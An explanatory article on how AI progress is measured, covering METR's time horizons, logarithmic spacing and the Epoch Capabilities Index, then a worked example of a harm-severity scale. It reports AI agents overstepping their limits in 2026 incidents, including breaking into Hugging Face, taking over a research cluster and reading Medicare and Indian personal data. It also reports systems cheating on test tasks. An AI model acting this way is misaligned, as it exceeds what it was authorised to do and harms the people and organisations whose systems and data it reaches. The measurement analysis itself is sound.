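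For example, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 with logarithms to base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. The curve then gives o1 an 80% chance of success on an 8-minute task, 50% on a 39-minute task, 35% on a 78-minute task and 9% on a 10-hour task. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap Kwa and colleagues found.

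The time horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025.

### Hours of labour and amounts of ability

Hours are a ratio scale of human labour, since a two-hour task contains twice as much work as a one-hour task if the same people do both. But this does not show how much more capable a system with a two-hour horizon is than one with a one-hour horizon. Dollars are also a ratio scale, yet in the American crime survey the amount stolen had to be about fifteen times as large for a theft to seem twice as serious.

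Treating hours as units of capability has odd consequences. In *General capability*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2026, Gregory Lewis compares two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

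On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, which seems far more plausible. The two horizons are uncertain, and Lewis notes that at 80% reliability the update is only 40% as large as everything before it. But the same problem arises whenever a quantity more than doubles, because the latest increase is then larger than all the earlier ones combined.

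### The case for equal doublings

The main argument for spacing the scale by doublings is that success falls fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In the original data, this relationship explained about 80% of the variation in success. If all systems have the same $\alpha$, each doubling of a system's horizon raises its log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, whether the task takes a minute or a day.

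METR originally gave each system its own $\alpha$, so a doubling could change one system's chance of success more than another's. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a shared $\alpha$ predicts results on unseen tasks better by nearly every measure they tried. This supports treating doublings as equal steps, but only as steps in the chance of completing tasks like METR's.

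METR's chart plots horizons on a logarithmic axis against release dates, and critics say the straight line on it is a product of the logarithm. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, argues that accuracy alone predicts this line. A system solves roughly the share of tasks that are shorter than its horizon, so if tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of time, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to its score. METR's tasks range from about 1 second to 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings, so each doubling adds about 1/16.7, or 6 percentage points. Lewis finds the same figure in METR's data. Steady gains in the score therefore appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

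However, the fit does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. If scores had stopped rising, the line would have gone flat. The task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50% is also the same whether the chart shows hours or their logarithms. The exponential growth in hours is therefore a real finding about these tasks, but the straight line does not show that capability itself grew exponentially or by equal amounts.

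The assumed curve can still distort a particular system's horizon. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

### An uneven stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of human working time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks, replacing the straight line between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve that could only rise. Difficulty was close to linear in log time over most of the range, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

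The new curves predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures, mainly because they improved the estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the difference could still be due to chance. One possible cause of the flat stretch is the time people spend on instructions. When METR reviewed recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, it found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time. If that share varies for reasons unrelated to difficulty, total time is a poor guide to how hard a task is.

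Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons ($R^2$ = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore measure ability on this set of tasks better than it measures hours. A system plotted at 10 minutes is in roughly the right place relative to the others, but its time horizon may not be 10 minutes.

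### If human time grows exponentially with difficulty

Lewis offers an explanation of why horizons might grow exponentially while ability grows linearly. Suppose a person's time on a task depends on its difficulty $d$ and the person's ability $a$ as

$$t=10^{\,d-a}.$$

Each extra unit of difficulty makes a task take a person ten times as long. If an AI system can handle tasks one unit harder each year, its horizon might be 10 minutes in the first year, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Its ability would rise by the same amount each year, and its horizon would grow exponentially because of how much longer people take on harder tasks.

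Some evidence supports this. Psychologists often find that completion times are lognormal (their logarithms follow a normal curve) and that differences in ability multiply the time a task takes. METR's timings also look roughly lognormal. Lewis adds that people do not usually describe human ability in orders of magnitude. By the rule of 6 points per doubling, an engineer who completed 70% of METR's tasks would have ten times the horizon of one who completed 50%, but few employers would call the first engineer ten times as capable.

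This makes logarithmic spacing attractive but does not prove it right. The same results would fit if ability doubled whenever the horizon did and our intuitions compressed large differences, as they do with brightness. Lewis accepts that the choice is partly a matter of interpretation. The formula also implies that a task's length depends on who does it, because people with one more unit of ability would finish every task in a tenth of the time.

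### Hours as something employers buy

An employer may reply that hours are what matter, because labour is paid by the hour. On this view, a system that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much, regardless of how its intelligence has changed. Lewis considers this reply reasonable but thinks it helps only a little.

How much a longer time horizon helps with a job depends on how long the job's tasks are. Suppose a team spends 70% of its hours on tasks of under two hours, 10% on tasks of two to four hours and the rest on longer ones. If a system's horizon doubles from two hours to four, the share of the work it can attempt rises only from 70% to 80%, and it will still fail many of the tasks it attempts.

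In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa makes a similar point. Even if a system with twice the horizon needs half as many human interventions, each failure will probably be more complex and take longer to fix. Kwa also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success at them, although the price should be a decent guide to the hours involved.

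Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from OpenAI and Google suggesting that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Hours are still a sensible unit for the work in a single delegated task, but an employer also needs to know what the tasks are and what it costs to check the results.

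### Whether later doublings are easier

If capability were proportional to hours, each doubling would be a larger advance than the last. Lewis treats all doublings as equal, and some forecasters think later doublings are smaller advances. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires planning, checking and recovering from mistakes.

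Kwa and colleagues argue more formally that if anyone builds an AI system that can succeed at least half the time at every task human experts can do, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Such a system would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. The argument does not show when the faster growth would start.

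A simple model of errors gives a different result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that an AI system's chance of success may fall exponentially as tasks get longer, as in radioactive decay. If, in each minute of human working time, the system has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task, halving that chance always doubles the horizon. Later doublings would be easier only if halving the error rate became easier. However, this model would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap.

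The result also depends on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR uses a fixed 50% standard even though people also become less reliable on longer tasks. Measured the same way, METR's paid testers had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, though Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early.

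One could instead define the horizon as the task length at which AI becomes less reliable than people. Suppose that on one-minute tasks a system's log-odds of success are 2 higher than a person's, and that each doubling of length lowers them by 0.6 for the system and 0.4 for the person. The system loses its lead after $2/(0.6-0.4)=10$ doublings, at about 17 hours. If the system's log-odds fall by only 0.5 per doubling, it keeps its lead for 20 doublings, or about 17,000 hours. If they fall by 0.4, it never loses its lead. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong discussion, describes this effect but warns that the trend in the models' slopes is noisy.

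The assumption strongly affects forecasts. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Ten doublings would then take 26 months, and infinitely many would take 40. At a constant four months per doubling, 40 months would bring only ten doublings. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, ten would take 64 months.

In the January note, Kwa says that a forecasting model by the group AI Futures is highly sensitive to a similar parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". Changing this parameter can move the model's predicted date for the first AI that automates coding to anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on its true value.

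Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis gives no clear sign that doublings above 30 minutes get easier, but their longest tasks take about 30 hours. Shorter doubling times would not show that later doublings are easier, because the horizon would also double faster if companies spent more on research or used AI to speed it up.

### Whose hours, and how to count them

Some errors in the human times do not affect the measured rate of progress. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that affect short and long tasks differently can change the doubling time.

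The table shows how much various choices can matter.

| Choice | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Timing outside contractors instead of people who maintain the code | Tasks take 5 to 18 times as long |
| Using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean | Average times rise by about 25% |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | Horizons of leading systems fall by about 30%, possibly by 0% to 60% |
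| Testing visual computer use instead of software | Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter |

The contractors were slower because they did not know the code. In one case, a problem in METR's own software took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. AI systems' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A one-hour horizon may therefore mean an hour of a newcomer's work, which an experienced employee could do in a few minutes.

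The choice of average matters because people's times vary widely. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the arithmetic mean is 2.5. METR also leaves out failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues say this probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because testers often failed them more than half the time.

Noise in the human times can also bias the horizons. METR (2026) examined this in March and thought the noise would probably make the 50% horizons of the most capable systems too long. The 30% correction in the table comes from only one approach, and METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

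Not every task has a measured time. In the original set, researchers estimated the times of 21 tasks. In the later set of 228 tasks, experts estimated the times of 29% because METR could not get valid measurements. Kwa says that most of the longer tasks have estimated times, so a systematic error in the estimates could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

Another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, shows how this can happen. Its annotators estimated how long an engineer would need to fix each software problem. Kwa and colleagues timed people on four problems labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and the times were 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, over eight times the 3.9 minutes the researchers had assigned to that group. For two problems labelled as taking 1 to 4 hours, the estimate was about right.

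Weaker systems solve mostly the easy problems, so the low estimates made their horizons too short but barely changed those of stronger systems. This may be why horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled every 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent systems on METR's tasks. Only six people were timed in this check, but the result shows that uneven errors in the anchors can change the apparent speed of progress as well as its level.

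An hour of human work also means different things in different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, often with weaker data. Kwa later wrote that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software but far shorter in visual computer use, partly because AI systems had trouble seeing what was on the screen. For video understanding, Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success. Where the correlation is that weak, a horizon in hours is of little use for predicting which tasks a system can do.

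How AI attempts are scored also affects the time horizon, especially when a system cheats. Suppose a system makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks, of which 8 succeed honestly, 4 pass by breaking the rules and 8 fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out and 60% if they count as successes. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 per doubling, the horizons are about 5, 8 and 13 hours, respectively. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that cheating on one task made no meaningful difference to their results, but cheating would matter more if a system did it often on the longest tasks.

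### The end of the ruler

A horizon is reliable only if the test includes enough tasks of about that length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range that contained the leading systems' horizons in 2025, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

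METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is well beyond the old 16-hour limit, but the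 human times for the added tasks are estimates.

The new evaluations also include work that depends on judgement. AI systems designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based on tasks that a program can mark may therefore be weak evidence of how long a system can work on problems without a clear right answer.

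Extending the scale to longer tasks with measured times would take many hours of human work. METR's original timings took 2,529 hours. Having four people each complete a single one-month task, at 167 working hours a month, would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of that total. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that there is no reason to assume difficulty will keep rising steadily with the logarithm of time on longer tasks, so researchers would have to check the spacing again as they added those tasks.

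## Spacing taken from a statistical model: the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's scale is based on an external measure, the time people take to complete each task, but few other benchmarks include such timings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not need them. According to Epoch AI, the index combines AI systems' scores on 41 benchmarks. A statistical model uses those scores to infer both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each system is, so the spacing of the index depends on the model's assumptions.

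### Putting different tests on one line

A single benchmark rarely tracks progress for long, because scores cluster near 0% when it is too hard for the systems tested and near 100% when it is too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind, whose systems appear on the index, funded the paper.

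Ho and colleagues assume that scores follow the logistic curve:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the system's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. If the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, but only over a narrow range of capability.

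When the same system has taken several tests, we can use its scores to compare their difficulty. For example, Epoch AI lists one version of GPT-5 mini with 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for a school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. If both slopes were 1, these scores would put the system 1.3 units above OTIS Mock AIME and 1.5 below FrontierMath, making FrontierMath about 2.7 units harder. We could then compare a system that took only the practice paper with one that took only FrontierMath.

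A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. The paper estimated 253 of these values from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of its 179 systems and 38 benchmarks.

The model is a version of item response theory, a family of psychometric models that relate answers to the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Such models normally use answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score because question-level results are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

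### Where the zero and the unit come from

Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or halving them all and doubling the slopes, would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which they did by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65.

The published index instead uses two AI systems as reference points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by Epoch AI. In the paper, the same systems score 1.81 and 2.65, so a gap of 0.84 units became 20 points, or about 24 points per unit. GPT-5's score rose from 2.65 to 150 only because the scale changed.

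As with temperatures, this conversion changes the ratios between scores. GPT-5 scores 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the paper's scale and 15% higher on the index. Ratios between gaps stay roughly the same. OpenAI's o3 is 83% of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 in the paper and 85% of the way on the index. These two figures differ slightly because Epoch refits the whole statistical model as new scores come in, which can move systems whose own results have not changed.

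### What the assumed curve decides

Suppose two systems score 27% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Reversing the logistic curve puts the first system 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the second 2 units above it, so they are 3 units apart. A system that scored 50% would be 1 unit above the first and 2 units below the second.

These sizes come from the curve. We could instead use the S-shaped curve

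$$P=1-e^{-e^{x}},$$

which rises slowly at the bottom and approaches 100% quickly. It puts the three systems at −1.16, −0.37 and 0.75, so the steps are 0.79 and 1.12. The unit is arbitrary, so what matters is the ratio between the steps.

| Assumed curve | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|
| The curve above | 1.4 |
| Straight line from 0% to 100% | 1.7 |
| Normal curve | 1.9 |
| Logistic curve | 2.0 |
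| Mirror image of the curve above | 2.7 |

With other scores, progress can speed up on one scale and slow down on the other. If yearly releases score 30%, 60% and 85%, the steps are 1.25 and 1.33 on the logistic curve, so progress is speeding up slightly. On a straight line, the steps are 30 and 25 percentage points, so it is slowing down.

With many benchmarks, researchers can check which curve predicts scores better. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two predicted scores about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.864 and 0.868).

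The choice of curve probably matters little for the broad trend. A critic of the index found that its values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the systems' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much the same. But ranks are not evenly spaced measures of capability, since a company could add ten ranks by dividing one upgrade into ten releases. The similar trend on the index's chart is therefore weak evidence that the index has the right spacing.

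### Equal slopes, or order alone

If every benchmark had the same slope, the formula would be the Rasch model, and the units would have a clear meaning. With a slope of 1, a system one unit more capable than another would have 2.7 times the odds of success on every benchmark.

We can check this by comparing two systems on an easy test and a hard one. Suppose the first scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, while the second scores 88% and 50%. The second system leads by 1 unit of log-odds on both tests. If it had scored only 40% on the hard test, its lead there would have been 0.6, and no Rasch scale could have reproduced both results. As in the gap test for judgements, the same gap must be equal wherever it is measured.

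AI benchmarks differ too much to share one slope, so the index gives each its own. A one-unit lead then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.6 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.5 and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. Researchers could try to assemble benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but they would get an interval scale only for the log-odds of answering those questions correctly. That would not show that the skill behind the answers rises by equal amounts, and Michell would ask for evidence that the skill is a quantity at all.

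Mokken scaling assumes only that a more capable system does at least as well on every test, whatever the shape of the curve. This assumption is much easier to satisfy, but it yields only an ordinal scale.

The index lies between these extremes. It allows different slopes but assumes that every benchmark has the same curve once it has been shifted and stretched, so a rise from 20% to 40% on any benchmark must represent as much capability as a rise from 90% to 96% on it. This is doubtful for some benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that guessing can keep weak systems at 25% on a multiple-choice test, and that mistakes in a benchmark can keep strong systems below 100%.

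### Joining tests end to end

School test makers have faced a similar problem, because a 7-year-old and a 15-year-old can't usefully take the same mathematics test. In an approach known as vertical scaling, they give neighbouring year groups some questions in common and use these to link the tests in a chain. Depending on the scaling method, the same children can seem to learn faster or more slowly as they get older, and there is little independent evidence to show which is right.

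The joins between benchmarks are fragile. For example, suppose systems X and Y take both an old benchmark, with a slope of 1, and a new one. They score 50% and 56% on the old benchmark, a gap of 0.24 units of capability. On the new one they score 27% and 38%, a gap of 0.5 in log-odds, so the new slope is about 2. A later system, Z, takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%. Its lead over X is 2 in log-odds, or about 1 unit of capability.

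If Y had scored 53% on the old benchmark, the new slope would be 4.2 and Z's lead would be 0.5 units. If Y had scored 59%, the slope would be 1.4 and the lead would be 1.4 units. An error of three percentage points can therefore halve the apparent size of a later advance or increase it by about 40%.

More shared systems would average out such errors, but the index has far less data than a school test, which may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils. The missing results are also not random. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which older systems were tested on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on 1,055. It warns that if the pool of questions has changed, ability estimates from different periods are not directly comparable unless researchers adjust for the change.

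Different versions of the index also have little overlap. Anthropic has built its own from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and the online reference page *Epoch AI* explains that scores from Anthropic's version can't be compared directly with the public ones. The website Globaia reports that METR used Anthropic's version in a November 2026 assessment of whether AI research at the company was accelerating.

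Another criticism is that benchmark designers avoid tests that every current system would pass or every one would fail, so new benchmarks tend to detect small differences between the leading systems. In the critic's analysis, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep without the fitting procedure's penalty on steep slopes. If the fitted slopes of the new benchmarks are too shallow, recent systems will look further apart than they are.

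Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by leaving some out at random, 100 times over. The leading systems' rate of progress usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the full data, so the rate doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. The test can't rule out a bias that affects most of the newer benchmarks, because the remaining benchmarks would still share it.

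### What a point means

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

Researchers could test the claim that two jumps are equally impressive by asking people to compare them, since impressiveness is a matter of judgement. The informal evidence doesn't fit this claim well. When Ho and colleagues included older data, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The second jump was about 1.6 times the first, but they note that many people found it less impressive. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the jump seem smaller, and that the early scores are unreliable. If the releases are the reason, impressiveness depends partly on how companies divide their progress into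 releases.

The table shows some of the leading systems in Epoch AI's figures from early September 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

| System | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
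| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year. Among non-reasoning models, the rate was 6 points a year. The intervals for the last two systems overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain.

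### A straight line and an exponential

The index rises roughly linearly over time, while METR's time horizons grow exponentially. Both can be true of the same systems because METR's curve uses $\log h-\log t$ where the index uses $C-D$, so the logarithm of the horizon corresponds to capability. If $\log h$ rises linearly with $C$, equal steps in $C$ multiply the horizon by the same factor.

Ho and colleagues found that they do track each other fairly well. They fitted

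$$h=e^{\,3.69C-4.58}\ \text{minutes},$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.85 for the logarithm of the horizon. At 0.55 units a year, a system with a capability of 2.0 would have successors at 2.55 and 3.1. The formula turns these equal steps into horizons of 16 minutes, 2 hours and 16 hours.

At launch, Epoch estimated that each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 index points. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points more than Opus 4.5 and its horizon is 1.3 doublings longer, or about 4 points per doubling. In minutes, that gain was larger than all earlier progress combined, but on the index it is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

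This agreement gives some support to treating doublings as equal steps. But both scales get their spacing from a logistic curve, and both rely heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch could also publish $e^C$ instead of $C$, which would fit the scores equally well and make the index rise exponentially too.

### The bend in 2024

Both the index and METR's horizon began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 8 points a year before April and 15 afterwards, and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon from October. Ho and colleagues also found an acceleration in April, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

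Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. The first three accelerated. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other systems gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch interpolated between releases, so more frequent releases can't explain it.

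Changes in the benchmarks might explain the acceleration. The mathematics measure combines a 2021 benchmark with newer ones, and the critic found that the older one has a slope 30% to 40% lower. METR also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and long tasks can separate systems more sharply. If one system gets each step right 90% of the time and another 95%, they complete a chain of ten steps about 35% and 60% of the time. WeirdML is a single benchmark rather than a combination, and it shows no acceleration.

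The newer benchmarks also focus more on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Suppose a system gains 2 units of reasoning skill and nothing else. Its average skill rises by 0.6 if reasoning counts for 30% of the tests, and by 1.4 if it counts for 70%. The reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many of these benchmarks, so the index can't easily separate the models' improvement from the change in the tests.

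Epoch explains the WeirdML result differently. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their systems for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. Both explanations fit the result.

Part of the acceleration METR found could also have occurred because leading systems in 2023 and 2024 passed through much of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. But that would have sped up progress only temporarily, and horizons have kept doubling quickly at longer lengths.

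Reasoning models alone also don't explain the timing well, because the index's break came five months before their release. In Epoch AI's figures, the best score among systems other than reasoning models rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 between March 2023 and February 2024, then reached 137.6 in the following year. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but the faster rise suggests that something else also changed, either in the systems or in the tests.

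Progress in mathematics and programming probably did accelerate, since developers deliberately trained systems on problems that a computer can mark. How much it accelerated, and whether the acceleration extends to other work, is much less certain. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It also says that its analysis is limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks that span enough generations of systems. With such a benchmark, researchers could look for the bend without joining an old test to a new one.

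## Building a scale when the anchors are disputed: a worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes its spacing from benchmark scores. AI harms produce no such scores, so evenly spaced levels of harm have to be based on people's judgements. Suppose we want to build a severity scale for unauthorised actions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own by running programs and using websites. Seven incidents from 2026 can serve as the first reference examples. The incidents are real, but the judgements about them below are invented to show the arithmetic.

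### Stating the attribute

The builder first has to say in one sentence what raters should compare. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* calls incidents at Indian organisations worse "in one respect" than earlier ones in Australia, because agents in India read personal data. By another standard, the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was worse than the Indian incidents, because the agents there exploited software flaws, whereas in India they apparently used access that somebody had left exposed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a post on Planned Obsolescence by one of the outside investigators both call the breach a "warning shot", which is a judgement about future risk. Raters using these different standards could order the incidents differently without anyone making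 a mistake.

The builder might choose the wording *how much harm an AI agent caused to people or organisations by going beyond what its task authorised*. This excludes both what an incident reveals about the future and attacks in which criminals direct an agent. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* describes one such campaign, which India's cybersecurity agency treats separately.

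The same article quotes an official's view that the damage in India was relatively limited because the AI companies noticed in time. Some raters may therefore consider the damage that occurred and others what could have happened, so the instructions should limit ratings to harm that occurred.

### Writing the cases

Each case is one factual line. It leaves out how the agents got in, because raters should judge the harm and not the agents' ingenuity. It also leaves out which AI company was responsible.

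| Case | What raters read |
|---|---|
| Note | An agent left an unauthorised note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Outage | Heavy use by agents put an AI company's internal software service out of action. |
| Medicare files | An agent opened non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI company found no evidence that it had reached patient records. |
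| Research cluster | Agents gained full control of a group of computers that an AI company uses for research. |
| Three companies | An agent broke into the systems of three companies during testing. |
| Indian records | Agents read personal data and confidential business records at several Indian organisations. |
| Hugging Face | Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. |

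OpenAI describes the note, the outage, the research cluster and the Hugging Face breach. The Hacker News reports the Medicare case in *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026), and iAfrica mentions the three companies. Aryan reports the Indian case in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*.

Most of these accounts rely on what AI companies disclosed, and later investigations may correct them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) mentions reports by two independent firms, which the builder can compare with OpenAI's account. For other incidents, there may be no second account. The builder should therefore date each line and keep its wording fixed. If investigators later found that an agent had read patient records, the corrected line would be a new case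 with its own position.

The cases should also differ widely in severity. In Chen and colleagues' rating tool, the person who starts a scale draws random examples, replaces those that are too alike, and places the rest relative to one another. Their results also suggest keeping any familiar wording alongside the examples, since disagreement about age rose by about 60% when photographs of people of known age replaced the scale in years.

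### Asking which gap is larger

Raters first say which case is worse in each of the 21 possible pairs, which gives the order. When everyone agrees, these votes give little information about how far apart the cases are. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) plots the probability of a unanimous vote at different distances. With few raters, even a short distance remains plausible after a unanimous vote. For example, if a quarter of all possible raters would disagree with the majority, a panel of five would still vote unanimously for the majority's choice 24% of the time, and a panel of thirty would do so 0.02% of the time.

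Raters then compare gaps. For example, they might judge whether harm increases more from the outage to the Medicare files or from the Indian records to Hugging Face. In *MLDS*, Knoblauch and Maloney prefer such questions to Thurstone's method, partly because raters compare the gaps directly, which makes it clear what the resulting scale measures.

The two gaps in a question should not overlap. A rater who compares the gap from the note to the outage with the gap from the note to the Medicare files can answer correctly just by knowing that the Medicare case is worse than the outage. Seven cases give 35 questions without overlaps, one for each way to choose four cases.

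The builder should also use the same wording throughout, asking either which pair is further apart or which pair is closer together. Shi and Eskew (2023) warn in *Criterion effects in maximum likelihood difference scaling* that "similar" is not always the opposite of "different", so the two questions may not be interchangeable.

In Chen and colleagues' study, comparing two items took raters about 11 seconds. If a gap question takes twice as long because it involves four cases, 35 gap questions would take about 13 minutes.

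### Fitting the positions

Maximum likelihood difference scaling, which Maloney and Yang introduced in 2003, turns the answers into positions. Write $\psi_a$, $\psi_b$, $\psi_c$ and $\psi_d$ for the positions of four cases in order of severity. The model assumes that a rater compares the two gaps with some random error, which follows a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the rater calls the upper gap larger is then

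$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\psi_d-\psi_c)-(\psi_b-\psi_a)}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the two gaps are equal, $P$ is 0.5. If, in question $k$, $n_k$ raters choose the upper gap and $m_k$ choose the lower one, the probability of all the answers together is proportional to

$$L=\prod_k P_k^{\,n_k}(1-P_k)^{m_k}.$$

A computer finds the positions and the $\sigma$ that make $L$ as large as possible. The zero and the unit are free, so the builder can provisionally put the note at 0 and Hugging Face at 10. That leaves five positions and $\sigma$ to explain the answers to 35 questions. Suppose 40 invented raters answer all of them and the fit gives $\sigma=2$ and these positions:

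| Case | Position | Gap from the case above |
|---|---|---|
| Note | 0 | |
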